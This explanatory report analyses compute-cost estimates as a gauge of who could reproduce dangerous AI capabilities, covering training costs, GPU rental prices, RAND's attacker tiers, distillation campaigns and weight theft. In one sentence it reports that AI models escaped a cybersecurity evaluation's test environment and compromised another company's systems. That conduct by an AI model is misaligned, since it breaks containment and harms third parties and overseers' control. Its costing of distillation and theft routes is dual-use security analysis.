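# Compute cost as a measure of who could reproduce a dangerous AI capability

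## What a compute-cost estimate claims about a threat

A compute-cost estimate puts a price on the computation behind something an AI system has done. When a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, such as finding exploitable software flaws, analysts estimate what the computing cost and infer who else could reproduce the ability. If reproducing it takes a billion dollars, presumably only a few governments and very large companies could do so, but if it takes a thousand dollars, almost anyone could. Cryptographers reasoned this way long before large language models existed, and the method suited their problem well. It suits AI less well because a single dollar figure has to stand in for several separate judgements.

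### Basic terms

*Compute* is the processing work of training or running an AI model, or the hardware that does this work. The usual unit of work is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Analysts quote training compute as a total number of FLOP, whereas chip speed is measured in FLOP per second.

During *training*, a model learns from large amounts of data, which produces a very large set of numbers called the model's *weights*. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of AI development. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights from theft equates this to thousands of GPU-years, or thousands of years of work for a single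 specialised chip. The report cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and gives a figure of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both were *frontier models*, among the most capable of their time.

Running the finished model to get outputs is called *inference*. A single use costs very little, but popular models have so many users that, Sastry and colleagues estimate, most AI compute now goes into inference. Providers meter it in *tokens*, which are short words or parts of words; three English words make about four tokens. In 2024, RAND estimated that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

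Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, which makes it an *open-weight model* that anyone can download and run. Anyone can also train it further (*fine-tuning*), typically with far less compute than the original training took. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot withdraw them, charge for use or refuse a user.

### Three things "replicate" can mean

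According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped the test environment of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The question of what it would cost to replicate this could mean any of three things.

A compute-cost estimate could refer to the price of training a model as capable as OpenAI's from scratch. This takes frontier-scale compute, as well as data, algorithms and engineers.

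Someone asking what a capability costs could want the price of obtaining *any* model that has it, by the cheapest route. The actor might rent access, download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one (*distillation*), or steal the weights. The *replication cost* is the least an actor must spend to obtain such a model, and it can be a tiny fraction of the price of training. According to RAND, reproducing a model's weights takes everything that went into the original, while an actor who already has the weights needs only the compute for inference and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

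A compute-cost estimate could also refer to the price of repeating one particular attack with a suitable model already in hand. This is the inference cost of one attempt multiplied by the number of attempts needed. Repeating the attack might well cost less than the original, since the attacker now knows it is possible. It might also be impossible at any price, because the victim has fixed the flaw.

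Compute-cost estimates for the same event can differ by several orders of magnitude, depending on whether they include the cost of getting the model. Suppose a laboratory reports that its unreleased model carried out a simulated attack for $20,000 of compute. That is a fair estimate of what it would cost someone who has the model to repeat the attack. Anyone else would first face the cost of getting such a model, which can't be estimated from the $20,000 figure.

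### Why analysts count compute

Compute is one input among several. Sastry and colleagues list data, algorithms and human expertise beside it, and give four reasons for singling compute out:

- It is detectable, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power.
- It is excludable: a seller can refuse to supply a chip, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy.
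- It is quantifiable, in operations per second, memory and communication bandwidth.
- Its supply chain is highly concentrated, with a small number of firms dominating several of the key steps in making AI chips.

Only part of the case for governing AI through compute applies to estimating threats, mainly the method of counting operations. An analyst can estimate the number of operations from a model's size and the amount of its training data, then convert that number into dollars at market rates. These rates exist because most developers rent their compute, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market outside China. There is no comparable market rate for the know-how to keep a training run of that size from failing.

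Compute broadly tracks capability. Sastry and colleagues regard the amount of compute as one of the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact, all else equal. They also report the objection that training compute is only a high-level proxy for what a model can do. Compute may also be easy to measure without being what holds attackers back. If most would-be attackers lack something other than processing power, even a precise estimate of compute cost measures a less important barrier.

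### The inference in five steps

Written out in full, the reasoning from a cost to a threat goes like this:

1. Name the capability.
2. Find the cheapest route to it.
3. Price the compute which that route needs.
4. Compare the price with the budgets of different actors.
5. Count the actors who can pay.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the most explicit version of this claim in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, for the case where every actor trains its own model. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = H(*i*) operations, where H depends on hardware prices. Those operations produce a model with performance *p* = A(*b*), where A depends on how good the algorithms are, so *p* = A(H(*i*)). They suppose that a "Capability X" appears once performance passes some level, which we can call P.

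A compute-cost estimate for a dangerous capability gives the smallest investment that would reach the required performance with the hardware and algorithms available at the time. The actors who could reproduce the capability are those who can spend at least that much. Pilz and colleagues divide actors into large compute investors, secondary actors such as smaller companies, and compute-limited actors such as individuals and academics. These groups gain the capability in that order as hardware and algorithms improve, so any estimate needs a date.

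To keep the model simple, the paper initially assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better hardware and algorithms, and that actors have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. It relaxes all three assumptions later. It introduces other assumptions with the individual steps.

In this framework, performance is something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a model predicts the next word, while a capability is a real-world task, such as solving a coding problem. Performance improves smoothly with compute, but capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict, so the performance level P that a capability requires is usually a guess until some model has passed it. The estimate also depends on how the capability is described, because "can find software flaws" and "can break into a well-defended company unaided"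 might have very different costs.

An analyst can observe only the method the demonstrator used, and a frontier developer has little reason to choose the method that needs the least compute. A demonstrated compute cost is therefore better read as an upper bound on the minimum needed, and only for somebody with the same model and skill. The true minimum could be much lower, for example if a specialised system is enough. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, which Pilz and colleagues put at three orders of magnitude below OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-3 of the same year. They worry that narrow biological models of this kind could be dangerous without ever needing a large training run.

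The same amount of compute costs some buyers more than others. Google, Meta and Amazon develop their own chips, and their internal teams probably pay less than an outside customer would. A cloud list price is therefore a reasonable estimate of a newcomer's cost but may be too high for an incumbent.

Comparing a capability's compute cost with an actor's budget assumes that anyone with enough money can buy the compute. But actors can be denied access to chips, as Sastry and colleagues stress, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to its adversaries. North Korea therefore might not have been able to train GPT-4 even if it had the money. RAND cites an allegation that the country spends roughly $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, which is five to ten times GPT-4's reported training cost.

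RAND points out that a cost estimate can also overstate the obstacle an actor faces. In its example, an analyst prices a tool for breaking into a web browser at $500,000. A state that routinely develops and reuses such tools pays far less for one more operation than it would cost to build the capability from scratch.

A count of the actors who can pay to reproduce a capability includes everyone with enough money and leaves skill and motive to be assessed separately. CSIS describes a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible. Each actor starts with part of the ladder already built from expertise, equipment, access and staff, and an AI model adds rungs. Two actors with the same amount of money can therefore be at very different distances from the same harm after buying the same model.

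### The older case: breaking a cipher

In November 1995, seven cryptographers and computer scientists met for a day in Chicago to work out how long an encryption key had to be, with support from the Business Software Alliance, an industry body. Their report, *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996), contains all five steps in nearly pure form.

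A key is a secret number, and its length in bits fixes how many possible keys there are. Each additional bit doubles the number. An attacker who knows no better method can try the keys one after another ("brute force") and will on average find the right one after trying half. At the time, US policy generally limited mass-market encryption software for export to 40-bit keys, while the government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES) used 56. Blaze and colleagues asked what various attackers could do to each:

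| Attacker | Budget | Equipment | Time to find a 40-bit key | Time to find a 56-bit key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian hacker | tiny | scavenged computer time | 1 week | infeasible | 45 bits |
| Pedestrian hacker | $400 | programmable chip | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | programmable chips | 12 minutes | 18 months | 55 bits |
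| Corporate department | $300,000 | programmable chips | 24 seconds | 19 days | 60 bits |
| | | or custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | |
| Big company | $10 million | programmable chips | 0.7 seconds | 13 hours | 70 bits |
| | | or custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

The small-business row is easy to check by hand. A programmable chip that tested 30 million keys a second cost $200, or about $400 mounted on a card, so $10,000 bought 25 of them. Together they tested 750 million keys a second. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, and an average search covers half of them, about 3.6 × 10^16. At 750 million a second, that takes 48 million seconds, or 556 days, the figure Blaze and colleagues give in another copy of the table. If the equipment runs continuously for three years before it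 wears out, it finds about two keys, at roughly $5,000 each.

The report separates the budget an attacker needs before finding any keys from the cost of each key once the equipment is running. Custom chips cut the cost per 56-bit key to $38, but only an organisation able to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars up front could get keys at that rate. A hobbyist with $400 faced a cost of $5,000 per key and a wait of 38 years. AI also combines a large outlay on training with a small charge per use, but outsiders can often pay only the small charge because developers sell access by the token.

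Comparing prices with budgets at the top left of the table would have missed two French graduate students who had recently broken a 40-bit key in a few days. They used idle time on their school's computers, at no cost to themselves or the school. So the number of actors who can pay is not even an upper limit on the number who can act.

Still, this is probably close to the best case for the method. The analyst knows the number of operations in advance, and the search is certain to succeed if it runs to the end. The work divides perfectly among machines, so twice the hardware takes half the time. The only important difference between the attackers in the table is money. None of this is true of an AI system looking for a way into a computer network. Nobody can say beforehand how many attempts it will need, or whether any number would be enough.

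Blaze and colleagues assumed in their calculation that no method is faster than trying keys, but they warned that cryptographers regard this as "a rash assumption". A faster method could only make the attack cheaper, so their figures were a ceiling on the attacker's cost. For that reason, they called the recommended key lengths minimal.

The defender could also make the attack harder by lengthening the key, and AI has no obvious counterpart to this. Each added bit doubled the attacker's work and added almost nothing to the defender's. The report could therefore recommend at least 75 bits for immediate protection against the intelligence agency and at least 90 for new systems. The second figure allowed about 14 bits for twenty years of cheaper computing, rounded up. An estimate that an AI capability costs $20,000 to reproduce doesn't lead to a similar recommendation, because knowing the cost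 doesn't give anyone a cheap way to raise it.

### A modern ladder of actors

For AI, the nearest thing to the 1996 table is a set of five "operational capacity" categories that RAND drew up with the help of security experts in 2024. They describe operations that try to steal model weights:

| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | no infrastructure, no access to the target |
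| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable | several weeks | up to $10,000 | personal infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million | major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but real access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | a year | up to $10 million | vast infrastructure, state support |
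| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND presents these as thresholds along a continuum, with each category including the capacities of those below it, and acknowledges that a single scale simplifies a great deal. The scale is still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting the know-how behind AI models, reprints it with the same dollar figures.

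Unlike the attackers of 1996, RAND's attacker categories differ in much more than money, which makes them more realistic but harder to compare with a compute-cost estimate. An OC4 operation has a hundred people working for a year on $10 million, or $100,000 each, and RAND's definition doesn't divide that sum between salaries, tools and anything else. The operation would have rather little left for compute if wages come out of the budget, but might have nearly all of the $10 million if they don't.

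Each budget on the ladder is ten or a hundred times the one below it, so the effect of an error in a cost estimate depends on how close the estimate is to a budget limit. The imaginary $20,000 attack from earlier costs twice what an OC2 operation can spend and a fiftieth of what an OC3 operation can. If that estimate were three times too high, a lone professional could afford the attack, but if it were ten times too low, the attack would still fall within an OC3 budget. GPT-4's reported training cost of $78 million is well above the OC4 budget and well below the OC5 budget, so on this scale only a state's highest-priority operation could have paid for it. The companies that train such models are not on the ladder, because RAND built it to classify intruders.

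The ladder gives some help in counting actors, but only at the top. RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can each mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, and reserves OC5 for a handful. It gives no number for the hobbyists in OC1 or the lone professionals in OC2, the people who could newly reproduce a capability if the compute price were low.

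## The cost of training a capable model from scratch

Training a model from scratch is usually the most expensive way to obtain a dangerous capability. It is also the only way for an actor who cannot rent, download or steal a model that has the capability, so its cost matters most when the capability exists only inside a company that guards its weights. The calculation is simple, but published figures for a single model can differ by a factor of twenty, mostly because they include different costs.

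### The calculation

An estimate of the compute cost takes three steps:

1. Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
2. Chip-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600)
3. Cost = chip-hours × hourly price

*Parameters* are the numbers in a model's weights. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. These are two of the six operations. The other four are used to work backwards through the model and calculate how each parameter should change. *Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

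Training a model with 0.9 trillion parameters on 18.5 trillion tokens takes 10^26 FLOP, which is also a threshold in some AI laws. The model sees about twenty tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the most out of a compute budget. Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022 and still widely used, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, each chip does 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the run needs about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs $139 million. A cluster of 32,000 H100s would finish in three months.

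The result moves in proportion to the price and in inverse proportion to the utilisation:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | at $1.70 | at $2.00 | at $2.95 | at $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93 million | $157 million | $185 million | $273 million | $417 million |
| 40% | 69 million | $118 million | $139 million | $205 million | $313 million |
| 50% | 56 million | $94 million | $111 million | $164 million | $250 million |

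The highest cost here is more than four times the lowest, but the difference hardly affects which of RAND's categories of attacker could afford the training. Every figure is far above the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation and below the $1 billion budget of an OC5 operation.

When developers publish their chip-hours, the calculation can be reversed to find their utilisation. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 6 million hours on Nvidia H200s for Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so Apertus's developers got about 29% utilisation. The 40% in the example may therefore be slightly high, at least for a newcomer.

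Using a model's total number of parameters can also overestimate its training compute. Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model, and only the parameters in that part count towards training compute. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so putting the total into the formula would overestimate its compute by a factor of 18.

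### Rental prices in late 2026

Two dollars an hour was a reasonable price for an H100 in 2024 and 2025, but by late 2026 it was too low. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 an hour for 28 November, which raises the cost of the example run from $139 million to $205 million.

H100 rental prices have risen after a long fall, although chips normally lose value as they age. The composite index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025. One-year contracts rose from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The firm attributes the rise to demand for AI agents and open-weight models, and to memory prices that made new servers more expensive and delayed some data centres.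 Later in 2026, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz calculated that H100 rents had risen 35% since January, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

H100 rental has no single market price, though. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, well above the $2.74 that customers in the transaction index were paying. The cloud company Nebius had just raised its list price to $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

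A rental price is also useful only if chips are available to rent. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and that half of the providers it asked could not supply even 64 H100s or H200s. AI laboratories usually secure clusters of tens of thousands of chips through contracts of four or five years. If a newcomer had to rent 32,000 H100s for four years at $2 per chip-hour, it would commit to paying $2.2 billion to do a $139 million training run. It could use or sublet the remaining time, but it would need enough credit to sign the contract.

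Export controls make it even harder to know what price an actor faces. The United States barred sales of the H100 to China in 2022, yet Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* quotes rents there of up to 14.76 yuan an hour, or roughly $2. That is no higher than American prices, but it doesn't show whether a Chinese customer could rent 32,000 H100s.

### Several costs for one model

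*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough public study of training costs, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it covers models published up to the end of 2023. The researchers, from Stanford University and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared three ways of costing a model.

Their preferred method for the final training run charges it only for the value that the hardware loses while the run is using it, plus the electricity. They assume that progress in chip design takes about 28% off a chip's value each year, and calculate:

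Hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A chip that loses 28% of its value a year depreciates at a continuous annual rate of 0.32. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, a chip worth $30,000, including its share of the server and network, would cost about $1.10 an hour. This method suits a company that owns its hardware and will use it again.

The simpler method multiplies chip-hours by the historical price of renting from a cloud provider, as in the worked example above. It gave costs about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues think it overestimates what frontier developers pay, because those developers mostly own their hardware or have private rental agreements.

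The third method covers the model's whole development, including experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and research staff pay. The study estimates that development as a whole takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run, based on evidence about several models from 2020 to 2022 and about Meta's computing infrastructure.

For GPT-4 alone, these choices produce very different sums:

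| What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Loss of hardware value and electricity, final run (Cottier and colleagues) | $40 million |
| Training cost cited by RAND | $78 million |
| Loss of hardware value over the whole development (Cottier and colleagues) | $90 million |
| Buying the hardware for the final run (Cottier and colleagues) | $800 million |

The gap between $40 million and $78 million is about what one would expect between owning the chips and renting them. The gap is wider for Gemini Ultra, where the estimate is $30 million and RAND cites nearly $200 million. Google trained that model on its own chips, which it doesn't sell, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what the chips cost to make.

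Staff pay would add substantially to any of these sums. Across the four models the study examined in full, pay for researchers, engineers and managers, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of total development cost. Energy made up only 2% to 6%. The staff figures are rough because they rely on contributor lists and assumptions about what share of their time each person gave. The study leaves out the cost of acquiring training data and the cost of data centre buildings.

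The study also found that the cost of the final training run for models near the frontier of compute had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. On that trend, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The ownership and rental methods gave similar growth rates, so the trend is more reliable than the cost estimate for any particular model.

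### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 with open weights and an unusually detailed account of how much compute its training used. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $5.576 million. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million of the hours. Training it to handle longer documents took 119,000, and the final stage, which made it into a usable assistant, took 5,000.

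The reported hours are consistent with the size of the model, although *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubted these numbers. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over the reported pre-training hours, each chip would have averaged 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second, about a third of the H100's peak. Scaling formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million hours, which is close to the reported figure. Both checks rely on DeepSeek's own count of training tokens, but anyone can confirm the number of parameters from the published weights.

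DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million by pricing time on its cluster of 2,048 chips as though it had rented them, and counted only the official training of V3. The report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also omits wages and the purchase of the chips, and presumably the cost of developing R1, a DeepSeek reasoning model whose outputs helped to train V3. The developers never had to go back to an earlier version during training, so there was no failed final run to add.

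Later writers often dropped these qualifications. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, compares the $5.6 million with $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4 and concludes that DeepSeek-V3 was far more cost-efficient. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison, using about $100 million for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Neither passage mentions the excluded research or addresses whether the OpenAI figures cover the same costs. DeepSeek probably did train its model cheaply, but the ratio between these figures can't show how much cheaper it was than OpenAI's models.

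Simpler mistakes appear in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a study of automated research tools. One machine-written statement gives DeepSeek's training time as 2,788 million hours, a thousand times the correct figure. A human annotator accepted it. The automated checker caught the error but wrongly added that the $5.6 million training cost was an outside estimate that DeepSeek had never reported.

Comparing chip-hours is more reliable, because both figures cover final training and neither depends on the price of renting chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours with 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse and trained on better chips. DeepSeek used about an eleventh as many chip-hours as Llama.

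A threat assessment could change depending on what the $5.6 million figure includes. If it is the full price, it falls within the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation. If experiments raise the compute bill by the factor of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues estimated, the total is $7 million to $22 million before wages, and such an operation might well be unable to afford it. An operation that wanted DeepSeek-V3 itself would not need to train it, because the weights are free to download.

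### Training after pre-training

DeepSeek-V3's post-training, the last stage, took 5,000 chip-hours and was a tiny part of its total cost, but this stage can be much larger. It can include *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and its developers adjust the weights to favour whatever worked. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a reinforcement learning stage for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model, that used 512 H800s for three weeks. That stage took about 258,000 chip-hours and cost $0.53 million, around fifty times as much as DeepSeek-V3's entire post-training.

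The formula works poorly for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates large amounts of text, at roughly two operations per parameter per token, and then trains on some of it at the usual six. Estimating the total requires knowing how much text the model generated and how much it trained on. Developers of closed models rarely publish either number.

A later model can also take less training compute than the one before it. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. So a more capable model didn't necessarily cost more to train.

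### Experiments and failed runs

The final training run is a small part of what a frontier developer spends on research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of models it released. The other 90% paid for experiments at different scales, generating synthetic training data, basic research and other work.

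Epoch AI estimated this split by combining press reports of OpenAI's total compute spending with its own estimates of what each released model would have cost to train at cloud prices. It counted only the run that produced the released version, not the trial runs developers use to prepare for it. The spending figures are shaky. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI used reported projections of $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for research compute, and called the resulting estimates "quite uncertain".

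A ratio of ten to one is well above the range of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues used, but the two don't necessarily conflict. Their range covers the compute used to develop one model, while the OpenAI estimate covers all of the company's research for a year, including failed ideas and work on models it hadn't released. Epoch AI reports that experiments also use more compute than final training runs at other AI laboratories.

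### The missing figures for 2026

There appears to be no public estimate of training compute or cost for any closed frontier model released in 2026. Their developers don't publish the parameter counts, training tokens or chip-hours needed to calculate one. Each developer's total compute is also hard to estimate. An Epoch AI author who set out to measure frontier developers' share of the world's AI compute admits to having no great estimate for each of the five with the most resources.

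If the cost of the most expensive training run has kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, it would have reached about $860 million in September 2026. The confidence interval for the growth rate gives a range of $450 million to $1.7 billion. This is a guess at what the most expensive model would cost a developer who owns the hardware, and individual models can depart far from the trend, as GPT-5 did. Data on overall spending doesn't narrow the range much. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, but nobody outside the company knows how much of that went into a particular model.

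Claims about who could match a closed model of 2026 by training their own are therefore weaker than they may sound. We can reasonably say that a lone hacker couldn't do it, since even the example run costs well over $100 million. It is much harder to say whether ten organisations could or fifty, because that depends on whether the bill is nearer $200 million or $2 billion. An announcement that a new model has a dangerous capability is not evidence of what the model cost to train.

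### What a follower would pay

The cost of reproducing a dangerous capability probably falls between the cost of the final training run and the leading developer's total research spending. Someone trying to reproduce the capability knows that it is possible, and may know from published papers which approaches work. Epoch AI argues that if most of the leader's spending went on exploration, a competitor who learns from the results could match them for a fraction of the original cost.

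But a follower could pay for the final run alone only if it got everything right the first time. Pilz and colleagues point out that large training runs are a difficult engineering problem that takes talented researchers, and that leading companies may have hardware and algorithms that nobody else has. A closed developer can also withhold its choice of data, its reinforcement learning tasks and how it fixed an unstable run, so a follower has to work these out through its own experiments and failures. A developer that publishes its methods, as DeepSeek did, gives followers a much better start.

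At November 2026 prices, the final run for the 10^26 FLOP model costs $205 million. Multiplying that by 1.2 to 4 gives a compute bill of about $250 million to $820 million, before wages. This seems the most sensible range for a competent follower, although the multiplier comes from models that predate large-scale reinforcement learning. Those models do include one built by a follower, OPT-175B, which was Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Applying OpenAI's company-wide ratio would give $2 billion, which is likely an overestimate for a developer who wants only one model and doesn't need to do the research for the next.

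These sums assume that the follower can rent chips. A government that no cloud provider will serve may have to buy them, in which case the relevant cost for GPT-4 was closer to $800 million than to $40 million. Access to chips may also be a bigger obstacle than money. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China. For a developer in that position, 69 million chip-hours is a more useful estimate than $205 million.

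## The cost of copying or adapting an existing model

Few actors would train a model from scratch if they could get a suitable one some other way. The replication cost is the price of the cheapest route that works:

Replication cost = min(train, rent, distil, steal, download, fine-tune)

An estimate based on training from scratch is an upper bound, because an actor may be able to copy or adapt an existing model for less. Either route works only if the actor can use it and the resulting model has the capability. The estimate is close to the true cost only when neither route is available, for example because the developer doesn't sell the model and guards its weights well, and nobody has released anything comparable.

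| Route | What the actor pays for | Rough price | What the actor gets | Main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | chips, experiments, staff | $250 million to $820 million for compute | its own model | the model may fall short |
| Rent access | tokens | $85 for 100 million tokens | use of the original | the provider can refuse or watch |
| Distil | tokens, then training | $0.5 million to $5 million | a partial copy | some skills may not transfer |
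| Steal | a break-in, then hardware | $1 million to $1 billion, depending on security | an exact copy | the theft may fail |
| Download | hardware or hosting | nothing for the weights; up to about $120 an hour to run them | a model some months behind | the capability may not be there yet |
| Fine-tune an open model | training compute and data | under $100 to over $500,000 | a model better at chosen tasks | the base model limits the result |

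### Renting access

Renting is usually the quickest way to use a frontier model, and it gives the actor the original rather than a copy. It is also cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a price of roughly $85 for a run of 100 million tokens (about 75 million words of English) on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A lone professional with a budget of $10,000, which is OC2 on RAND's scale, could buy more than a hundred such runs.

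A customer may not be able to use all of a model's abilities, because the provider can monitor use, block requests and close accounts. Tests often leave out these obstacles. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured the full ability of the American closed models by switching off the system-level safeguards that the public versions keep. The token cost of a successful test is therefore the cost to someone with unrestricted access. An ordinary customer might need many more attempts, or might never succeed.

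Providers also refuse to sell to some customers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, but resellers do. One reseller's network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Refusing to sell makes access less reliable, and perhaps more expensive, but doesn't prevent it.

### Distilling a closed model

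Distillation lets an actor that only rents access to a model train one it can keep. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said it had identified each company with high confidence from account and network data. Anthropic competes with all three companies and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls, which it already supported.

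Anthropic doesn't say how many tokens the exchanges contained, so a cost estimate has to assume a length. At $15 per million output tokens:

- 2,000 tokens an exchange makes 32 billion tokens, which cost $480,000.
- 20,000 tokens an exchange makes 320 billion tokens, which cost $4.8 million.

In *So you want to steal a model?*, the blogger zeetwii estimates a cost of $3.2 million, assuming 8,000 tokens per exchange and a price of $25 per million tokens. At $15 per million tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have cost only $4,500 to $45,000.

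These figures leave out input tokens, which can be numerous in long coding tasks. If each exchange also had 20,000 input tokens at $3 per million, the total would rise by about $1 million. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they paid list prices.

The actor must then train a *student* model on the outputs. Training a student the size of DeepSeek-V3 on 32 billion to 320 billion tokens would take about 5,000 to 49,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At $2.95 an hour, that costs $15,000 to $146,000, much less than the outputs cost. The student can start as an open-weight model, so the whole project might cost $0.5 million to $5 million before wages. An OC4 operation could easily afford this, and an OC3 operation could afford the lower end of that range.

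Access and expertise may be harder to get than money. The companies averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account and needed a supply of new accounts to replace those that Anthropic banned. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. All three accused companies presumably had researchers who knew which outputs to collect and how to train on them, and a newcomer would need such researchers too.

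The price of distillation is useful for estimating replication cost only if the student model acquires the dangerous capability. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. So distillation can transfer most of a measured skill if the student is large enough.

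DeepSeek had full access to R1's written reasoning, which is valuable training material. Closed developers often hide their models' reasoning, and Anthropic reports that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's. Mathematics is also unusually convenient, because anyone preparing the training examples can check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

There is much less evidence about copying a competitor's model. Anthropic says that distillation can provide powerful capabilities at a fraction of the usual cost, but it doesn't measure any of the three companies' models before and after distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, a security company, suggested that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond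 to Axios' request for comment. Nobody has proved the claim, and similar test scores can't prove it, because a company could also reach them through its own research.

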